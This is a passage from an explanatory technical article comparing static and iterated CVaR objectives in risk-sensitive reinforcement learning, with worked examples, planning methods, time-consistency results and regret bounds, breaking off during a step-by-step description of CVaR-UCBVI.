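# Iterated CVaR and static CVaR in risk-sensitive exploration: regret, rare states and catastrophic trajectories

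## What do static CVaR and iterated CVaR each measure?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error, from rewards. The usual aim is the highest possible average total reward. The average can be high even if one run in a thousand ends in disaster, so researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replace it with a measure of how bad the bad outcomes are. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For an agent that acts over many steps, static CVaR applies this measure once, to the total reward of a whole run, while iterated CVaR applies it again at every step, to the value of what may follow. The two can rank the same pair of options in opposite orders.

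### The decision problem

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. Each episode starts in a fixed state s₁. At every step the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each episode ends after H steps, and there are K episodes in all. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards.

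The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from the transitions it observes. It follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022), the main work on learning under iterated CVaR, uses policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) studies static CVaR and lets the policy depend on the whole history of the episode, because the best action under this objective can depend on the reward already collected.

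### CVaR of a single random quantity

Let X be a random return, where higher is better. The value at risk (VaR) at risk level α is the α-quantile of X, that is, the smallest number x such that X falls at or below x with probability at least α. At α = 0.05 it marks the edge of the worst 5% of outcomes, but it gives no information about how bad those outcomes are. CVaR is their average. The general formula is

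CVaR(X) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α },

where "sup" means the highest value over all choices of b, E is the expected value, and (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of b, or zero if it does not.

Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.02, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.90. The mean is 0.94. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% consists of the 2% at 0 and another 3% at 0.5, so CVaR is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.3. The formula gives the same value at b = 0.5, where the average shortfall is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and 0.5 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.3. No other b gives a higher value. Raising b increases the first term but also increases the shortfall in every outcome below b, so the value rises only while those outcomes have a total probability under α. The best b is therefore the VaR, which is 0.5 here.

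Many texts define CVaR more briefly as the average of X given that X is at or below its VaR. This definition is correct only when X has zero probability of exactly equaling its VaR. In the example, it would average the worst 10% and give 0.4.

CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary can reach by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply each probability by any factor up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) uses this description to connect CVaR with planning against a hostile environment. At α = 0.05 the largest factor is 20, so in the example the adversary raises the probability of the return 0 from 0.02 to 0.40, gives the remaining 0.60 to the return 0.5, and gets a mean of 0.3.

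These ideas come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". A position that never does worse than another must not count as riskier, and adding a sure gain to a position must lower its risk by exactly that amount. Doubling a position must double its risk, and the risk of two positions combined must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR can fail the last one.

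The formula with b comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). They wrote it for losses, so a confidence level of 0.95 in their version corresponds to α = 0.05 in the reward version. They used it to find low-risk portfolios by linear programming and assumed, for simplicity, that the distribution of losses had no jumps. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) covers distributions built from scenarios and finite samples. An MDP with finitely many states and fixed rewards needs this general version because its return can take only finitely many values.

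### The two objectives

Static CVaR treats the return of an episode as the random quantity X. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

CVaR(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H),

where rₕ is the reward at step h. Only the probability distribution of the total matters, a property called law invariance. Two policies with the same distribution of returns have the same static CVaR, even if one of them settles the outcome at the first step and the other leaves it open until the last.

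The iterated objective has no single formula in terms of the total. Its definition works backwards from the end of the episode. Write Vₕ(s) for the value of being in state s at step h under a given policy, and Qₕ(s,a) for the value of taking action a there. After the last step nothing more can happen, so V at step H + 1 is zero. For each earlier step,

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + CVaR of Vₕ₊₁(s′), with s′ drawn from p(·|s,a),

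and Vₕ(s) is Qₕ(s,a) for the action that the policy picks. To find the best policy, the agent takes the action with the highest Q at every state and step. With three steps, and with each CVaR taken over the next random move, the value at the start is r₁ + CVaR(r₂ + CVaR(r₃)).

Static CVaR and iterated CVaR differ when α is strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so both objectives reduce to the ordinary expected return. As α goes to 0, both tend to the smallest possible return, the limit that Du and colleagues call Worst Path RL.

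Iterated CVaR came from insurance research. Actuaries call CVaR the conditional tail expectation, and Hardy and Wirch (2004), in *The Iterated Cte*, extended it to several periods by backwards iteration. They proved that the resulting measure is coherent and consistent over time, meaning roughly that later re-evaluation does not overturn earlier judgements, and applied it to an insurance contract with guaranteed payments at maturity and at death. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) had already argued, in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, that risk over several periods raises its own questions, including how to use information that arrives along the way, which static CVaR leaves out of the evaluation.

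### One catastrophe, two valuations

Suppose an episode returns 0 if a catastrophe occurs, which has a total probability of 0.0025, and 1 otherwise. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes includes all the catastrophes (0.25% of episodes) and another 4.75% that return 1. Static CVaR is the average return over that 5%, which is 0.0475/0.05 = 0.95 regardless of how the catastrophe comes about.

Iterated CVaR depends on how the episode reaches the catastrophe. If a single random draw decides the outcome, iterated CVaR applies CVaR only once and the value is again 0.95. Now suppose that the catastrophe needs two bad draws in a row, each with probability 0.05. After a bad first draw, the worst 5% of next states consists entirely of the catastrophe, so the value of the agent's current state is 0. At the start, the worst 5% of next states consists entirely of that state, so the value of the whole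 episode is also 0, the same as if the catastrophe were certain.

Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of the catastrophe by 20 once, from 0.0025 to 0.05. Under iterated CVaR, it can do so at each draw, which multiplies the probability by 400 and raises it to 1. Splitting the same total probability differently between the draws gives iterated values between 0.05 and 1, because the adversary cannot raise the probability of a draw above 1 and so cannot apply the full factor of 20 to a draw whose probability already exceeds 0.05.

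| Chance of a bad first draw | Chance of a bad second draw, after a bad first | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The 0 in the middle row is desirable only in some applications. An agent with this objective will accept a sure return of 0.01 to escape a risk of one in 400. That may be right for a helicopter flying above people, which is one of the uses Du and colleagues have in mind, but almost anywhere else it gives up a lot of return. Devolder and Lebègue (2014), in *Iterated VaR or CTE Measures*, met the same problem in a model of a pension fund with a guaranteed rate. They found that iterated measures can make the required capital costly, and warned that the safety level should be chosen carefully. Applying a 5% level at every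 step is much stricter than applying it once, at least in cases like this one.

Iterated CVaR at level α can differ from static CVaR at the smaller level obtained by raising α to the number of steps. Du and colleagues show this with a medical example in which outcomes are measured as costs. One treatment is followed by two random draws, each of which goes badly with probability 0.01. Two bad draws mean death, at a cost of 1, a single bad draw costs 0.5, and a full cure costs 0. At α = 0.05, the iterated CVaR of this treatment is 0.2, while its static CVaR at level α² = 0.0025 is 0.52. The iterated figure is lower because the recursion also takes a CVaR after a good first draw, and that calculation includes patients who are fully cured.

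The same example is meant to show that the two objectives favour different treatments, but the published arithmetic contains an error. Iterated CVaR gives the first treatment a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 0.2, so it favours the second. For static CVaR, Du and colleagues compute 0.43 for the first treatment and 0.501 for the second, and conclude that it favours the first. The 0.501 assumes that every survivor in the worst 5% has a cost of 0.5, but only 1.98% of patients have that cost. Another 0.01% die, and the remaining 3.01% of the worst 5% are fully cured. The correct static cost of the second treatment is (0.0001 × 1 + 0.0198 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.2, so both objectives favour it.

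The two objectives can still lead to different choices, and the two-draw catastrophe is a simpler example of this. An agent choosing between that gamble and a sure return of 0.9 would take the gamble under static CVaR, which values it at 0.95, but would take the sure return under iterated CVaR, which values the gamble at 0.

Wang and colleagues describe iterated CVaR as the more conservative of the two, which fits the catastrophe example but is not true in general. Suppose α is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states. In the first state, the return is 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. In the second, it is always 0.4. The worst half of all episodes consists of the 12.5% that return 0 and another 37.5% that return 0.4, so static CVaR is 0.3. The recursion gives the first state a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 0.4. The worst half of next states is then the second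 state alone, so iterated CVaR is 0.4. The first state is left out because its value is higher, even though it is the only state from which the return can be 0. Iterated CVaR averages over the next states with the lowest values, and these may not include the state that can lead to the worst outcome.

### Regret

Both lines of research judge a learning agent by its regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable value of the objective and the value of the policy that the agent used. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, then

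static regret = Σₖ [ highest CVaR of the return over all policies − CVaR of the return under πₖ ],

iterated regret = Σₖ [ highest V₁(s₁) over all policies − V₁(s₁) under πₖ ].

Both sums run over the K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero and the agent is learning. A reckless policy adds the same regret whether the episode happens to end well or in disaster, because the gap depends on the policy and not on luck.

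Low regret under one objective does not imply low regret under the other. In the choice between the two-draw gamble and the sure return of 0.9, an agent that gambles in every episode has a static regret of zero and an iterated regret of 0.9 × K. An agent that always takes the sure return has a static regret of 0.05 × K and an iterated regret of zero.

The published bounds also use different units. Du and colleagues let each step's reward be as high as 1, so the return over H steps can reach H. Wang and colleagues scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1. In a 100-step task, a gap of 0.01 per episode on the second scale is a gap of 1 on the first, so the same learning curve has 100 times the regret on the first scale. Wang and colleagues divide other researchers' bounds by H before comparing them with their own. This conversion is exact for both objectives, because multiplying every reward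 by a constant multiplies CVaR by the same constant. Even in the same units, Wang and colleagues' scale is more permissive, since it allows a task to give its entire return in a single step. The converted bounds share a unit but still apply to different gaps, one in static CVaR and the other in iterated CVaR.

Deng and colleagues use another convention. Their episodes never end, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the value of future rewards at every step, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × CVaR of V(s′). The highest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of H. They count the samples an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy and do not measure regret.

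## Why does one objective allow step-by-step planning and the other not?

Suppose the agent knows every transition probability and only has to compute the best policy. Under iterated CVaR, it can work backwards from the end one step at a time, much as it would to maximize the average return. The same procedure can return the wrong policy under static CVaR, because the best action in a state may depend on the rewards already collected and even on what would have happened on other trajectories.

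### The Bellman equation for iterated CVaR

Planning for the average return rests on the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of a state through the best values of the states that can follow it. Iterated CVaR has an equation of the same form. Writing V* for the best achievable value,

V*ₕ(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + CVaR of V*ₕ₊₁(s′) }, with s′ drawn from p(·|s,a),

and V* is zero after the last step. Working backwards, the agent notes the best action in each state, and when it reaches step 1 it has a complete policy, with one action for each state and step.

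Step-by-step planning works for iterated CVaR because CVaR is monotone, meaning that raising the value of a next state can never lower the CVaR over all next states. The agent therefore never benefits early on from planning to act badly later, so it can choose the best action in each later state separately. It can also ignore rewards it has already collected, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR and doesn't change how the options rank.

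The argument relies only on these two properties, so it applies to many risk measures besides CVaR. In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruszczyński (2010) derived such equations for a general class he called Markov risk measures, over both finite and discounted infinite horizons. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) extended the approach to costs without an upper limit.

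### A plan that the agent would later overturn

Static CVaR lacks this structure. For example, with α = 0.1, consider an episode that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a bad state. There, the agent chooses between a sure return of 4 and a gamble that returns 6 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

Viewed from the start of the episode, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those that pass through the bad state. They average 4 if the agent plans to take the sure 4, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if it plans to gamble, so the gamble has the higher static CVaR.

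Now suppose the agent reaches the bad state and applies the same rule, with the same α, to the returns still to come. The worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes all return 0, so the gamble is worth 0 and the agent switches to the sure 4. It switches even though its original plan already accounted for reaching this state.

Under iterated CVaR, the comparison at the start is the same as the later one. The bad state is worth 4 with the sure option and 0 with the gamble, and it alone makes up the worst 10% of next states at the start.

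| Evaluation at α = 0.1 | Gamble | Sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, at the start | 5.4 | 4 |
| CVaR of what remains, in the bad state | 0 | 4 |
| Iterated CVaR, at the start | 0 | 4 |

Under static CVaR, the best action in a state can depend on what the agent would have earned on a branch it can no longer reach. Changing the lucky branch's return in the example from 10 to 3 shows this. With the gamble, the worst 10% of episodes now consists of the 1% that return 0 and another 9% that return 3, an average of 2.7. With the sure option, the worst 10% all return 3. The sure 4 is now the better choice under static CVaR, although the options in the bad state haven't changed. Some researchers define time consistency as the absence of this kind of dependence.

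A Bellman equation for static CVaR would have to compute the overall CVaR from the CVaR of each branch, but the branch CVaRs do not determine the overall one. Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, give an example with four equally likely outcomes and α = 0.5. Converted from losses to rewards, the first option returns 0 or 0 in one branch and 1 or 2 in the other, while the second returns 2 or 0 in one branch and 1 or 1 in the other. Both options have branch CVaRs of 0 and 1, but over all four outcomes the CVaR is 0 for the first option and 0.5 for the second.

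Gérard and his co-authors also prove that a rating is time-consistent exactly when it can be written as a nested formula. Time consistency requires that two futures with the same beginning and the same rating tomorrow also have the same rating today. In a nested formula, today's rating depends on the future only through tomorrow's rating.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) names three ways an agent can respond to the conflict: precommitted, nested and fixed CVaR. A precommitted agent judges everything from the start and carries out the gamble, while a nested agent uses iterated CVaR. A fixed agent applies the same α to the remaining return at every stage, so it plans the gamble and then abandons it. Fixed CVaR is common in distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent learns the whole distribution of returns in each state and can easily read off the lower tail.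 *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed these methods learn policies that are optimal for neither the static nor the nested objective.

### Adding a budget to the state

A precommitted agent still needs a way to compute its plan without searching through every possible history. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, found one by starting from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The best static CVaR is a maximum over policies of a maximum over b, and the order of two maxima does not matter, so

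best CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over policies of E[(b − X)⁺] },

where X is the return of the episode. For a fixed target b, the inner problem asks for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b. An expectation can be computed step by step, because the average over all outcomes equals the average of the averages in each branch. The only obstacle is that the shortfall depends on the total reward, and the current state contains no record of it.

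Bäuerle and Ott therefore add one number to the state, the budget, which is the target minus the reward collected so far. In the finite-horizon reward form that Wang and colleagues use, the agent starts with budget b and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Write Wₕ(s,b) for the smallest expected shortfall from state s at step h with budget b. Then

Wₕ(s,b) = min over a of E[ Wₕ₊₁(s′, b − r) ],

and after the last step W is simply b⁺, the part of the target that the agent failed to reach. This is an ordinary Bellman equation on a larger state space. Its solution is optimal even among policies that may use the whole history, so the budget summarises everything about the past that matters. The general idea of enlarging the state for such problems is older: the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it back at least to a paper from 1977.

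In the example with the bad state, when the target is 6, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and a value of 6 − 0.06/0.1 = 5.4. The sure option falls short by 2 with probability 0.1, so its value is 6 − 0.2/0.1 = 4. The recursion therefore selects the gamble, as static CVaR requires. With a target of 4, it would select the sure option, which would have no shortfall and a value of 4.

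The agent must still search for the best target, which can be difficult. In the example, the value rises to 4 as the target goes up to 4, stays flat until the target reaches about 4.44, and then rises again to 5.4 at a target of 6. A search that moves uphill from a low target could stop on the flat stretch and return the wrong plan. This can happen because the best policy changes with the target, whereas the curve for a single fixed policy has only one peak or plateau. Bäuerle and Ott warn that this outer problem is in general not convex and call the practical computation "quite hard". They also show that the curve cannot change too abruptly, so a fine enough search will come close to the best value.

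One demonstration of the method uses a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, with a 0.8 probability of winning each. Before each game, the gambler chooses how much to bet. At α = 0.877, the best policy is to bet everything every time. The gambler then has about a one-third chance of winning all five games and ending with 160, and otherwise ends with nothing. At α = 0.025, the best policy is never to bet. Between these levels, the range of final capital narrows as α falls. At α = 0.508, the computed policy averaged 12.31 over the worst 50.8% of its simulated runs, while the all-in policy averaged 0 over its own worst 50.8%.

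### What the budget makes the agent do

The shortfall (b − X)⁺ also determines how the agent behaves late in an episode. Here b is now the current budget and X is the return still to come.

If the budget b is at or below the smallest return that can still occur, the agent is certain to meet the target. The shortfall is then zero whatever the agent does, so all actions tie. With non-negative rewards, this happens as soon as b reaches zero. From then on, the agent has no reason under this objective to earn more or avoid waste.

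If the target b is at or above the largest return that can still occur, (b − X)⁺ equals b − X in every outcome, and its expectation is b − E[X]. Minimising the average shortfall is then the same as maximising the average return, so the agent is risk-neutral. In the example's bad state, neither option can exceed a target of 6 or more, so the agent takes the gamble because it averages 5.4 and the other option averages 4.

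Between these extremes, the agent is averse to gambles whose outcomes lie on both sides of the target b and neutral about those that stay on one side, because each unit below b counts in full and anything above b counts for nothing.

Bäuerle and Ott give an example of the indifference, with costs instead of rewards and α = 0.5. The agent can finish at a cost of 0.5, or let a fair coin decide the next state at no cost. A bad toss leads to an unavoidable cost of 1 at the next step, which is 0.4 after discounting. After a good toss, the agent faces the original choice again, with one decision left, and could again choose the zero-cost option. For any plan that starts with the coin, the bad toss is the worst half of outcomes, so the CVaR of the cost is 0.4 whatever the agent does after a good toss. A plan that takes on the needless cost of 0.5 after a good toss therefore still counts as optimal.

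Iterated CVaR also assigns these two plans the same value at the start, but its backward recursion selects the free option because it optimises the action in each state separately. A designer using the budget method can get a similar effect by breaking ties in favour of the higher average return, which leaves static CVaR unchanged.

The budget method also has practical drawbacks. The budget is continuous, so a computer has to round it to a grid or approximate the value function in some other way. Muni and colleagues point out that all the information about the shortfall arrives at the end of the episode, which gives a learning algorithm little feedback before then. In the infinite-horizon version, repeatedly applying Bäuerle and Ott's equation converges to the right answer only within a restricted class of unbounded functions. Among bounded functions, the equation's only solution is zero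 everywhere, which is no help in choosing actions.

Muni and colleagues remove both problems by subtracting the current shortfall from the value function. Each step then has its own reward, b⁺ − (b − r)⁺, which is how much the step reduces the shortfall. For a non-negative reward r and a positive budget b, this is the smaller of r and b. The agent gets full credit for each reward until it reaches the target and none afterwards. The new equation has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

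### Adjusting the risk level instead

Another approach stores a risk level in place of a budget. Chow and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and it relies on the adversary who may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. Let ξ(s′) be the factor that the adversary applies to next state s′, and let Z be the return from the current state onward. For a given policy and, for simplicity, rewards that arrive only at the end,

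CVaR of Z at level α = min over ξ of Σ p(s′|s,a) × ξ(s′) × [ CVaR of Z from s′ at level α × ξ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states and the factors must leave the total probability at 1. The risk level thus changes along the way. In the example with the bad state, the adversary multiplies the probability of that state by 10 and raises the level there from 0.1 to 1. At level 1 CVaR is the mean, so the agent takes the gamble, which is the right answer.

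The approach became popular because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a budget can range as widely as the rewards. It also seemed to yield a single policy that would work for every starting α. Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a planning algorithm in which the agent picks the best action for each pair of state and risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this algorithm can return a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. The proofs had assumed that the order of the agent's maximum and the adversary's minimum could be swapped, which is not always true for CVaR. A similar decomposition does work for VaR.

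*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to policy evaluation. It reworks a counterexample from Hau and colleagues with α = 0.5, in which the agent moves to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁, the algorithm's policy takes action a₂ if the risk level is at most 0.5 and a₁ otherwise. In the algorithm's calculation, the adversary leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so the risk level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes a₂.

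When the agent follows this policy, it takes a₂ on every visit to s₁, and the episodes that visit s₁ are exactly the worst half. To give them their full weight, the adversary would have to double the probability of s₁, which would raise the risk level there to 1. But at level 1 the policy switches to a₁. The calculation therefore never evaluates a₂ with the doubled probability, and it overrates the policy. The best action for α = 0.5 is a₃. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is never below the true static CVaR, and that it is exact for policies that ignore the risk level.

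Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy that sees only the state and the risk level cannot be optimal for every starting α. In the same example, the best actions in s₁ for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are a₂, a₃ and a₁, but the risk level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. The policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level, as they say the budget method does. However, the budget method does not need separate training, because α appears only in the outer search for the target. One table over states and budgets therefore serves every α, and Muni and colleagues use this to obtain policies for all risk levels in a single run.

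### Can a measure be both time-consistent and law-invariant?

Static CVaR is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the total, but it is not time-consistent. Iterated CVaR is time-consistent but not law-invariant, as the one-draw and two-draw catastrophes showed. A different measure might have both properties.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that very few do. Their theorem covers measures that never rate a higher return as worse and that rise by exactly c when a sure amount c is added. It also requires the measure to be "relevant", meaning that it registers every possible loss that has a positive probability. Under these conditions, a measure that is both law-invariant and time-consistent must be entropic. In terms of rewards, it must have the form

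value of X = −(1/γ) × ln E[exp(−γX)]

for some number γ. Positive values of γ express aversion to risk. As γ goes to 0 the formula becomes the mean, and as γ goes to infinity it becomes the worst possible outcome.

Entropic measures are time-consistent because their formula rests on an ordinary expectation of exp(−γX), which can be computed branch by branch. It is harder to prove that no other law-invariant measure is time-consistent. The proof starts with a fair bet that wins or loses a tiny amount, and with the sure payment that would exactly compensate for its risk. Law invariance and time consistency together force this payment to be the same at every date and after every history. The proof then imitates an arbitrary return X by a long series of such bets, stopped at a suitable moment. The payment for small bets therefore fixes the value of every other return, and a single number, γ,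 describes that payment.

The original theorem assumed infinitely many periods. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) proved in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two periods are enough to restrict the risk measure to the entropic family, so the restriction also applies to short episodes.

Doubling every reward doubles the CVaR, as noted in the previous section. Entropic measures generally lack this property. With γ = 1, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has an entropic value of about 0.38, and one that pays 0 or 2 has a value of about 0.57 rather than 0.76. Among entropic measures, only the mean and the worst case scale this way. Static CVaR meets all the other conditions of the theorem, including relevance, because a loss of size ε with a small probability p lowers it by εp/α. It can therefore be time-consistent only where it is also entropic, which happens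 at α = 1, where it is the mean, and in the limit as α goes to 0, where it is the worst case.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the conflict does not arise in every task. The theorem assumes that fresh randomness of any kind can occur in each period. If a single random draw settles everything in a particular MDP, the agent has no later occasion to change its plan.

The theorem also allows the budget method. Bäuerle and Ott observe that an agent can fix its target b in advance, instead of α, and measure harm as the shortfall below b. Its plan then stays optimal at every later step, as long as it updates the budget as rewards arrive. Such an agent minimises the expectation of a fixed function of the total, as in expected utility theory. The theorem does not apply to it because adding a sure amount c no longer shifts the value by exactly c. An unexpected gift at the start could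 change the agent's choices by bringing the target closer.

Beiglböck and colleagues argue that ordinary law invariance is too strict when information arrives over time, because two payments can have the same distribution even if one becomes known tomorrow and the other only next year. Their weaker condition, adapted law invariance, requires equal values only if both the returns and the timing of information match. Under a mild continuity condition, they prove that the relevant, time-consistent measures with this property are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure at each step, working backwards. Iterated CVaR is one of them. The coherent ones are all built from CVaR, since each step takes the most pessimistic of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

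Besides law invariance, iterated CVaR gives up a form of additivity that static CVaR has. If two investments always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other's losses, so the static CVaR of the pair is the sum of their CVaRs. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) reviews Delbaen's 2021 result that a coherent, time-consistent measure with this property can only be an expected loss, possibly under altered probabilities. Iterated CVaR at levels strictly between 0 and 1 is coherent and time-consistent but is not an expected loss, so it lacks this property. A designer who splits a reward into parts that move together therefore cannot simply add up the parts' iterated CVaRs to get the iterated CVaR of the whole.

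### Is time consistency worth having?

The argument for time consistency is that a rational agent should not make plans that it already expects to overturn. In the example with the bad state, an agent that plans by static CVaR and later re-plans ends up with the sure 4. By its initial objective, this is worth 4, while the original plan was worth 5.4. If the agent foresaw the switch, it would give up as much as 1.4 in every outcome to keep itself from re-planning. Kupper and Schachermayer connect such conflicts to a broader finding in decision theory that preferences violating the independence axiom of expected utility lead to dynamic inconsistency unless the agent updates them in a suitable way.

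The budget is an update of this kind. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) notes that precommitted and nested CVaR both lead to consistent choices, while fixed CVaR does not. A program that stores its budget will carry out the gamble as planned. The inconsistency returns if someone, such as an operator who takes over halfway, applies the original α to what remains. That person would see an agent about to take a 10% risk of getting nothing when it could have 4 for certain.

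Muni and colleagues defend static CVaR by arguing that it measures what people usually mean by tail risk, the average of the worst total outcomes. A nested value need not correspond to any part of the distribution of total outcomes, and they cite earlier work that found nested policies harder to interpret and often too conservative. In the two-draw catastrophe, reading the iterated value of 0 as a forecast of bad episodes would be badly misleading, since most of even the worst 5% of episodes end well.

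Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared the two objectives by training neural networks to hedge an option on a basket of assets, with daily trading over one year. The static policy was better at reducing risk at the end of the full year. Over shorter horizons, the policy trained on iterated CVaR had consistently lower risk, and its risk fell steadily as maturity approached, while the static policy's risk rose. Time consistency is therefore an advantage for a trader who must report risk every week or may have to close the position early, but a disadvantage for one who answers only for the final result.

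## How much regret does learning under static CVaR cost?

The planning methods above assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate them, and until its estimates are good, it will follow policies with a lower static CVaR than the best achievable. Regret is this loss added up over K episodes. The best known bound on it is of order √(SAK/α), and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the hardest problems. At α = 1 the bound becomes √(SAK), the usual rate for average return, so considering only the worst fraction α of returns multiplies the regret by √(1/α) once K is large. The first bound, from 2022, was larger by a factor of S√(H/α), and researchers needed four years to establish the current one.

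These bounds are all for tabular problems, where the agent can keep a separate count for every state and action, with returns between 0 and 1. They hold with high probability, and the formulas below omit constants and logarithmic factors. When regret grows as √K, the average gap per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes.

### Optimism through an imaginary state

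*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for static CVaR. Its algorithm uses optimism, a standard principle of exploration. Before each episode, the agent builds the most favourable model of its environment that the data still allow, and follows the best policy for that model. This policy is good if the model is accurate. Otherwise, it leads the agent to the states and actions where the model is too favourable, and the new data correct the model.

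To build the model, the agent adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step and has no exit. For each state and action, it takes the observed frequencies of the next states, lowers each one by a margin (though never below zero), and moves the removed probability to the imaginary state. The margin shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. An action it has hardly tried therefore seems almost certain to lead to the best possible future. The agent also shifts its estimates of the reward distributions upwards.

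The proof has to turn errors in probabilities into errors in CVaR. For this, Bastani and colleagues derive a formula that holds for any return X, continuous or not. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it reads

CVaR(X) = H − ∫ min(F(x)/α, 1) dx, with x running from 0 to H,

where F(x) is the probability that the return is at most x. If every F(x) is off by at most ε, the CVaR is off by at most Hε/α, and this is how a factor of 1/α enters the regret. Divided by H to match the scale used here, the bound is of order √(S³AHK)/α.

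The regret bound's growth with K is the best possible, because the average return is the special case α = 1 and no algorithm beats √K there. The bound depends too strongly on S, partly because of the margins. Subtracting about 1/√N from the estimated probability of each of S next states can remove S/√N in total, while the estimated distribution as a whole is typically off by only about √(S/N). Bastani and colleagues expected a more careful construction to avoid this loss.

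Bastani and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a small task in which an agent crosses a frozen lake by one of four paths of equal length and gets nothing if it slips into a hole. The rewards for the paths are 6, 4, 2 and 1, with success probabilities of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At α = 0.33 their CVaRs are about 1.07, 1.70, 1.39 and 1, so the path with a reward of 4 is best, although the path with a reward of 6 has the highest average return. Their algorithm converged within 40 episodes. UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm for the average return, never converged, and neither did a version of their own algorithm without the optimism. Learning tended to be slower at smaller values of α, as the theory predicts, because the estimate then depends on a smaller share of the episodes.

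### CVaR-UCBVI step by step

Wang and colleagues replaced the imaginary state with an exploration bonus, a correction that shrinks as data accumulate. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, applies the ideas of UCBVI to states that include the budget. As before, Wₕ(s,b) is the smallest expected shortfall from state s at step h with budget b. The agent does not know W, so it computes a deliberately low estimate, Ŵ. Each episode has four steps.

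1. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Working backwards from the end, it sets Ŵₕ(s,b) to the minimum over actions of the average of Ŵₕ₊₁(s′, b − r) minus a bonus, and replaces any negative result with zero. The average uses the estimated transition probabilities and the reward distributions, which the agent is supposed to know. After the last step Ŵ is b⁺. The minimising actions form the policy.
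3. It chooses the starting budget b̂ that maximises b − Ŵ₁(s₁,b)/α.
4. It runs the episode with this policy, starting from b̂ and subtracting each reward as it arrives, and adds the observed transitions to its counts.

Subtracting the bonus makes the agent optimistic because the shortfall enters the CVaR formula with a minus sign. If α is 0.05, the budget is 0.8 and the true shortfall is 0.01, the value is 0.8 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.6. If the agent underestimates the shortfall as 0.005, it computes a value of 0.7. As long as Ŵ is at or below W for every budget, the highest value the agent computes in step 3 is at least the best achievable CVaR.

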